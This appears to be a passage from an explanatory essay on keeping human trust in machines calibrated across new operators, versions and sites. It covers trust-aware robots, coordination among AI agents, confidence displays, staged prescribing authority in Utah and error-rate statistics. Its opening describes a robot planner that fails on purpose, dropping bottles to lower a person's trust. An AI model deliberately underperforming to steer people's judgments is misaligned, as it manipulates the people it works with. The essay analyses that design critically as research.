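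A new operator takes the can herself. By Bayes' rule, the robot's estimate of the chance that she has high trust falls from 50% to about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). At that estimate, failing with the bottles to lower her trust would save only 0.6 points on average, fewer than it loses, so the robot reaches for the glass. But she took the can only because her last job taught her to handle food herself. She does trust the robot, so she lets it continue and will probably see the glass break. If 40% of trusting people at her workplace would have taken the can, the correct estimate was 40%, and lowering her trust first would have saved 3.1 points on average.

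More data about her would eventually correct the estimate, but the glass may be broken by then. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a later planner that infers trust partly from takeovers, and mentions low trust as only one example of why a person might intervene. If takeovers have many causes, this planner has the same weakness. A change of shift adds another risk, because a robot that isn't told about the new operator will start with its estimate of the previous operator's trust.

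Even when the robot's estimate is correct, dropping three bottles on purpose will lead the person watching to undertrust it with the next bottle, which it can handle well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat trust as a single number and that separate values for different functions might be more accurate. With a single number, the robot can reduce overtrust in its handling of the glass only by also lowering trust in its handling of everything else.

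### Predicting new people and new tasks

Soh and colleagues measured how well models of trust predict people outside the training data. They repeatedly left out about three of their 32 participants, trained each model on the others and had it predict the missing ratings. The table compares the average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those from their test on unseen tasks.

| Model | New people, household | New tasks, household | New people, driving | New tasks, driving |
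|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| One trust score for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.195 | 0.208 | 0.222 |
| Trust that never changes | 0.249 | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.284 |

The hybrid model predicted trust almost as well for new people as for new tasks. But its advantage over a single trust score was smaller for new people (0.024 for the household robot and 0.036 for driving) than for new tasks (0.039 and 0.059).

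The new participants were also much like the earlier ones. Soh and colleagues recruited all of them through an online advertisement and flyers on one campus, and their average age was 24, with little variation. Retired nurses or army sergeants would be a harder test. There was some evidence that participants with more experience of robots trusted them more at the start. The Gaussian process models with imaginary past outcomes give everyone the same average history, so they would probably misjudge the initial trust of a group with a different background.

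### Partners the machine has never met

A machine can also depend on its early partners without any model of trust. Many AI agents learn through *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works better for contests than for teamwork. In a contest, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In one example, an agent that assumes perfect play expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human slips. In a team, the agent relies on the human to make the best choice. It expects 8 points but gets 1 when the human does something else.

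Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks fill a pot with onions and deliver the soup. They recorded people playing together in five kitchens, used the recordings to build a simple model that imitated the players, and trained an agent to work with that model. 60 people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the model scored significantly higher than agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

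The self-play agents had fixed habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for their human partner to deliver the soup from it while the partner was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Human players learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation. An experienced operator's good results with a machine may therefore depend on many small adjustments that a newcomer hasn't learned yet. Even an accurate report of those results could lead the newcomer to overtrust the machine.

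Training with imitations of people also has limits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitations learned from Carroll's recordings with the human games and found that the imitations did not cover the full range of human play.

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed a method called *other-play* for agents that will meet strangers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which, earning them 10 points if he is right and losing them 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Agents that practise together will settle on a code, such as "light on means cat", and earn 10. But two strangers are as likely to have opposite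 codes as matching ones, so relying on a code earns them 0 on average, while removing the wall always earns 5. Other-play swaps interchangeable labels, such as cat and dog, during training. Arbitrary codes then stop working, so the agent learns to remove the wall. The method works only if designers can specify which labels are interchangeable.

Hayler and colleagues tested language models, mostly from late 2025, on this game and eight others. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each treated its own code as the natural one, and they lost points when they played together. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, though it had no consistent code to use instead. Results for newer models were mixed. Giving all the agents the same short set of written principles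 about coordination led them to choose the safe option consistently.

Later in November 2026, a related team reported much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). They had language models write a program for playing a game, test it against itself for up to two hours, and revise it. The table gives average scores across six kitchens in a newer version of *Overcooked*. *Fictitious co-play*, one of the older methods, trains an agent with partners at different levels of skill.

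| Method | With its usual partner | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs by different models also worked well together. Familiarity with the benchmark probably doesn't explain all of this, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. The results may differ from Hayler's because the models were stronger and also had more practice, since Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision mattered.

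Another test used the card game Hanabi, which has a top score of 25. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with an unfamiliar bot that follows conventions used by human players. When the model had a written description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. A similar guide to the habits that members of a human team take for granted might help a newcomer.

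None of these partners was a person, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. Research with people continues on a smaller scale. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training with diverse partners often isn't enough, and report that a method exposing agents to many kinds of imperfect play worked well with human partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a study in which 40 people each played six rounds, with a different agent each round. The study was long enough to compare training methods, but far too short to show how a partnership develops over months.

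### Machines that adapt to each person

Designers have two main ways to prepare a machine for unfamiliar operators. They can train it with a wider range of partners, or let it adapt to whoever is using it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) takes the first approach. A model generates many simulated partners, and a small amount of human data is used to make them more lifelike. Carroll and colleagues suggested a version of the second approach, in which an agent stores several models of human behaviour and selects the one that best fits its current partner during play.

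de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, go further and want both sides to adapt. In their model, the person and the machine each use what they have seen to predict how trustworthy the other is, weigh the risks of working together, and adjust how they cooperate. Either can also deliberately help the other to reach the right level of trust. This is a proposal for research. The experiments they describe alongside it cover ways to measure trust and aids such as training and feedback for operators, and don't test mutual adaptation itself.

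Adaptation could solve the problem of the cook who uses the wrong pot, but it makes colleagues' reports about a machine less useful, because the machine behaves differently for each person. Suppose a machine inspects 1,000 parts. It rates 800 as low risk (1% faulty), 150 as medium risk (10% faulty) and 50 as high risk (60% faulty). Anna likes early warnings, so for her it flags every medium-risk and high-risk part. Ben kept ignoring its warnings, so for him it now flags only the high-risk parts.

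| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Parts flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged parts that are faulty | 45 (22.5%) | 30 (60%) |
| Parts not flagged | 800 | 950 |
| Faulty parts missed | 8 (1.0%) | 23 (2.4%) |

Anna can truthfully tell Ben that most warnings are false and that only one unflagged part in a hundred is faulty. If he believes her, he will trust the machine too little when it gives a warning and too much when it doesn't. The machine makes the same risk estimates for both of them, and each may have calibrated their trust perfectly through their own experience.

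Mutual adaptation could make a handover even harder. A person and a machine that adjust to each other for years may develop habits that only they share, much as self-play agents do. When the person leaves, the machine still follows those habits, and the newcomer has to work with conventions that they never agreed to and that may never have been written down. Resetting the machine would erase these conventions, along with anything useful it had learned about the job.

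Designers can reduce this problem by adapting only how a machine presents information and keeping its decisions the same for everyone. Anna and Ben could then share what they have learned about the machine, but Ben would again get warnings he tends to ignore. If the machine does adapt its decisions, it could show each user's settings, so that Anna could say which warning level her advice applies to.

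## Ways to restore calibration after a change

After a change, someone has to find out how reliable the machine is now and inform whoever decides when to rely on it. Differences training and compatible updates can do this when engineers know what they changed, and training a machine with varied partners prepares it to work with new people. Other methods use the machine's estimate of its reliability, practice, staged increases in its authority, or tests at the new site.

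### Confidence displays

An operator who knows only that a machine is right 80% of the time can't tell which answers to doubt. A *confidence display* shows how likely the machine is to be right for each answer. If the displayed confidence drops when conditions get worse, the operator can react before seeing a run of errors.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a continually updated display of a machine's confidence with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence. The second group made more accurate decisions about icing, according to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, and had fewer stalls caused by ice.

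Other results are less encouraging. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict incomes from census data with an AI's help. Displaying the AI's confidence improved people's calibration, as they followed the AI more when its confidence was high. But their final predictions were no more accurate, because they knew little about incomes that the AI didn't. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that information about an aid's confidence did not help people use the aid more accurately.

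These experiments show whether people can use a confidence score that varies from case to case. None moved a trained operator and machine to a new place.

### Cues that appear only when trust looks wrong

People may stop reading a display that is always on, and watching it adds to their work. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Okamura and Yamada instead had software monitor what people did and show a cue only when they seemed to be relying on the machine too much or too little.

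In an online experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes using a simulated drone. At each point, participants could leave the inspection to the drone or do it by hand, and the drone's reliability varied with the weather. Simple cues helped participants who overtrusted the drone to correct their reliance on it. This is one of the few tests of a method for restoring calibration after a change in surroundings, although the change was simulated.

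The software can recognise overtrust only if it has a good estimate of how reliable the drone has become. Experimenters set the drone's reliability in a simulator, but in the field it may still be unknown. A cue based on the old estimate would then encourage people to keep relying on the drone.

### A machine that asks for help

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) at HRL Laboratories tried to improve the confidence estimate itself. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability and picks the label with the highest one. Developers often treat that probability as the classifier's confidence, but it can be high even when the label is wrong. The researchers therefore used a second neural network trained to predict whether the classifier's answer was right.

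Sixteen of the laboratory's engineers and scientists worked with both versions, in two rounds of eight people. Each version labelled 50 photographs of things like birds and ships, with 80% accuracy. It signalled whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. The team lost points if the person supplied a label when the machine was right, or didn't when it was wrong. The table shows the averages from the first round.

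| | Ordinary probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Machine errors left uncorrected | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust ratings were about 34% higher for the version with trained self-assessment in the first round and 52% higher in the second. Both versions made the same number of errors, so higher trust alone is not an improvement. The fall in both kinds of mistake is better evidence of improvement, because a person who only trusted the machine more would have left more of its errors uncorrected.

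The task was also easy for people, who could probably have labelled nearly every photograph correctly and needed the machine only to flag which ones to label themselves. By contrast, when a machine refers an obscure scan to a doctor, the doctor may be no more certain than the machine.

In the first round, the machine asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50% and fell by five points whenever the person ignored a request. This could cause trouble with a complacent operator, because someone who overtrusts the machine and ignores its requests will receive fewer of them.

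All the photographs came from one standard collection, so the experiment did not test a change in surroundings. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees that a complex machine will assess itself accurately in a new situation.

### When the machine's confidence is wrong

A machine's confidence estimates come from a model that learned from past cases, so a change that makes the machine less accurate may also make those estimates less accurate. Suppose an operator is right 90% of the time, accepts every high-confidence answer and handles the rest by hand. The table shows 1,000 cases under the old conditions and two ways the same loss of accuracy could appear under new conditions.

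| | Old conditions | New conditions, confidence falls too | New conditions, confidence stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 942 right | 848 right | 848 right |
| High-confidence answers | 882 of 900 right | 588 of 600 right | 788 of 900 right |
| Cases the operator handles | 90 of 100 right | 360 of 400 right | 90 of 100 right |
| Team total | 972 | 948 | 878 |

The team loses 24 correct answers if confidence falls with accuracy, but 94 if confidence stays high, and then it does worse than the operator would alone.

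Worse, this operator looks closely only at the low-confidence cases, and the extra errors are among the high-confidence ones. Reviewing a random sample of high-confidence answers would expose the problem quickly. The success rate for these answers has fallen from 98% to about 88%, and by the same calculation as before, checking about 23 of them would give 20-to-1 evidence of the fall.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of estimating confidence on images and text increasingly unlike the training data. As the data shifted, accuracy fell and the confidence estimates generally became less accurate too. A simple correction that worked well on familiar data did poorly on shifted data, where combining several separately trained models worked better.

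Those models are old, but current language models have a related weakness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that training and testing reward models for guessing, because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis found high guessing rates in some current models, which is consistent with this argument. But those rates measure only what models do when they don't know the answer, which is one part of what happens when the surroundings change.

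Operators can also learn to depend on indirect signs of confidence. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models people searching aerial images with an assistant that was right 70% of the time. A display could show how many sensors the assistant had used and how old its data were. In the model, people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, including what the display showed. Those memories become misleading if the display no longer predicts the assistant's performance in the same way. Lebiere and colleagues were mainly concerned with enemies who tamper with a system, but a sandstorm could have the same effect by making each sensor worse without changing the number in use.

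### Practice and rising difficulty

Rehearsal lets people learn how a machine behaves before they have to rely on it. It suits new operators and can also prepare an existing team for a new place, if the rehearsal resembles that place. In Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Marine squads practised with autonomous ground and air vehicles while moving between open desert and mock city blocks. The programme's main aim was to improve the squads' awareness and coordination, and success at that doesn't show that they trusted the vehicles the right amount.

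Another DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, raised the difficulty in steps. It began with simulated dogfights between two aircraft, then added weapons and more aircraft. To study trust, researchers also put pilots in the back of a training jet with sensors that recorded their bodily reactions. The pilots had the impression that an AI was flying, but a safety pilot in front was carrying out the AI's commands.

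From December 2022, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board but did not need to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Moving from a simulator to the air is a large change in surroundings, but these flights mostly tested the machine's reliability. A pilot who never intervenes may have calibrated trust or may simply trust the AI regardless of its reliability. DARPA reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so a pilot's experience from the first flight was with a substantially different version.

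Training with progressively harder tasks shows people how well the machine performs at each level of difficulty. But some AI systems' failures don't match what people find difficult, so training for those systems should also include tasks that look easy but that the machine gets wrong.

### Exposure to failures

A trainee may finish a long course without seeing a reliable machine fail. If the machine is right 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 practice cases will include no errors. Instructors can solve this by staging failures.

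In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid make mistakes in training, while others had only been told that it might. The first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although still not completely. The experiment used only one plant and one aid, so it doesn't show whether the habit of checking would carry over to another machine.

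Staged failures can cause undertrust. If one practice case in five is a failure and the true rate is one in a hundred, trainees who judge by the practice cases will expect 80% reliability instead of 99%. Instructors should therefore give the true rate separately and use the staged failures to teach what an error looks like and when to expect one. Trainees can also pass this knowledge on to their successors.

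### Working jointly with the machine

People might learn more from acting together with a machine than from working alongside it. Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (2024). Eighty people, most of them aged 18 to 24, each worked with a virtual agent, RescueBot, to rescue flood victims in a computer game. In one group, the person and the agent could each do everything alone. In another, the agent cleared obstacles and the person carried victims. In the third, they could do these jobs alone or together, but working together was four times as fast. In the fourth, they had to do all the jobs together.

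RescueBot also forecast the weather three times. Its second forecast was wrong, and it apologised. Its accuracy was therefore 100% after one forecast, 50% after two and 67% after three. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each forecast.

| Way of working | Trust after 1st forecast | After 2nd | After 3rd | Correlation with RescueBot's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
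| Separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Joint work optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Joint work required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

In the groups that could or had to work jointly, trust fell further after the mistake and did not fully recover. Verhagen and colleagues interpret the higher correlations as a sign of more accurate calibration. But a correlation measures only whether trust rose and fell with the record, so someone whose trust fell much too far after one bad forecast could score as highly as someone whose trust fell by the right amount.

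The researchers also found no effect on whether people followed correct forecasts and ignored wrong ones. Joint work therefore changed what people reported, with no detectable effect on their behavior. Everyone stayed with one game and one agent, so the experiment did not test whether joint work helps after a change.

### Staged authority in Utah

An organisation can limit what a machine may do until there is enough evidence about it, instead of trying to change how far people trust it. It can do this when the machine, its version or its surroundings are new. Utah is using this method for AI systems that prescribe medicine.

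In October 2026, the state approved an app from the company Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

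- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the app referred to a person.

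ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes lighter checks, with one physician reviewing prescriptions in the first stage and only a weekly sample reviewed in the last. But the general rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* match the company's version. To move up a stage, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

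In a pilot, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). According to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, about three months into the pilot the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the company rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. That is reassuring about the checks, but physicians were stopping mistakes before they reached patients, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone.

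Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies define their own benchmarks and deploy systems before they are studied. He would prefer national licensing, with competence tests before a system is used with patients. The state replies that its AI office and the relevant regulator must approve every benchmark. The two positions are partly compatible, because a licensing test would cover only the cases it includes, so a licensed system would still need checking in each new setting.

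### What a good record can prove

Suppose that a machine's true error rate is *p* and that each case is independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 100 cases, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A record of 100 cases without an error therefore rules out error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Utah's target allows some disagreements, which makes the limits much looser.

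| Record | Highest rate it leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| No errors in 100 cases | 3.0% |
| No errors in 500 cases | 0.6% |
| 5 disagreements in 100 cases | 10% |
| 25 disagreements in 500 cases | 7% |

A disagreement with the app isn't always an error, since physicians also disagree with each other about acne creams. Reviewers will also miss some errors. If a reviewer who catches only 80% of errors finds none in 100 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3.7%. Two reviewers who each catch 80% independently would together catch 96%, which lowers that limit to 3.1%. The second reviewer would add much less if both tended to approve whatever the app suggested.

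Rare harms are harder to rule out. If one prescription in 2,000 causes a serious reaction, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 prescriptions will cause one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 prescriptions without a serious reaction. Utah limits this danger by restricting the app to low-risk creams and gels, which does more to prevent serious harm than 500 reviews could.

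Once the state allows 10% sampling, a decline in reliability takes ten times as long to detect. By the earlier calculation, the app would issue about 2,280 prescriptions before a drop from 99% to 97% became clear.

### What should restart the count

All these limits apply only to the version that handled the cases, and to patients like those it handled. Suppose an app has 500 error-free cases, 300 from before an update and 200 from after it. Based on those 200 cases alone, the new version could still have an error rate of 1.5%. The 500 cases support a limit of 0.6% only if the update did not make the app less reliable.

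A new version therefore needs a new count, but the developers can reuse the old cases. They can run the new version on the stored scans and questionnaires, and physicians can review only the answers that changed. This takes much less work than starting again with 300 new patients. Reusing cases won't help if the patients change, because stored cases from adults in Utah contain little information about patients elsewhere with different skin tones or phones.

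Doctronic's pilot shows how easy it is to include too many kinds of task in one count. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians would review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, then afterwards for the next 1,000, and then for only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. But the AI could renew nearly 200 medicines, so 250 renewals would average slightly more than one for each. The AI could have been allowed to renew blood thinners without advance review because it had a good record with allergy tablets.

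The state later changed the rule. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move up, and the state removed two drugs from the list. The contract now requires component-specific trust. This takes more reviews, since ten groups would need 2,500, so a regulator has to choose groups broad enough to reach 250 prescriptions but narrow enough that the prescriptions in each group go wrong in similar ways.

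Under the Doctronic agreement, clinical outcomes are also expected to feed back into the AI's training. If the patient count doesn't restart after each retraining, the AI could reach the sampling stage with a version that physicians have hardly reviewed. It would be sensible to restart the count after any update that changes more than a set share of the AI's answers, and after a move to new patients, drugs or equipment. When a new physician joins the review team, the AI's record stays valid, but the physician needs practice with cases the AI got wrong.

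A serious failure should also reduce a machine's authority. In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the event triggers an immediate return to full review by physicians. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes that pilots will usually cope better if control moves between them and the machine in small, reversible steps than all at once, except in emergencies that need immediate action. This is still a proposal, and Utah's abrupt return to full review seems reasonable for acne because a patient can safely wait a day for a prescription.

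### Testing at the new site

Hospitals can test a machine on their own patients before anyone relies on it. They record its answers without showing them to staff, then compare those answers with what happened.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) shows the value of testing a model where it will be used. The study tested a model, sold by the records company Epic, that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic had reported a predictive quality of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Among about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it was 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had the condition. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a doctor who relied on Epic's figures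 would still have overtrusted the model.

Unlike most of the experiments on displays and training, this study measured performance across a real change of site. It tested the model but not the doctors' trust, so the hospital still had to tell its staff the result. Such results also go out of date, so the hospital needs to keep checking a random sample of cases, including ones where the model gave high confidence scores, and to report missed cases and false alarms separately.

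### Written limits of use

Local test results are most useful to an operator when written as a list of conditions under which the machine is reliable enough to use. Automated driving engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, which can cover roads, speeds and weather. A written list helps newcomers most, because they can follow it on their first day.

A person or sensor should be able to check each limit. Operators may disagree about what counts as "poor visibility", so a limit should give a figure, such as "do not use when visibility is below 200 metres". Most of Utah's limits for the acne app can be checked in this way. The app must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. But the app calculates that score from its own analysis of the patient's face, so a fault in the analysis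 could also stop the limit from working.

Someone also has to act when the machine crosses a limit. SAE J3016, the main standard for automated driving, assigns this job by level of automation. At level 3, the car issues a request to take over and the driver must respond. At level 4, the car must be able to reach a safe state by itself if nobody takes over. A level 3 limit therefore depends on the driver being ready, and that readiness may decline after months without a request. In the F-18 shootdown, an order to ready the launchers caused a launch, which shows what can go wrong when responsibility is unclear.

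The people who take over must also have time to do the work. If the acne app issues 3,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10%, they review 300. After a severe adverse event they would have to review all 3,000, or do 6,000 reviews if the state again required two physicians for each. A company with only enough physicians for the sampling stage would have to turn most patients away or have its physicians approve prescriptions too quickly to catch mistakes.
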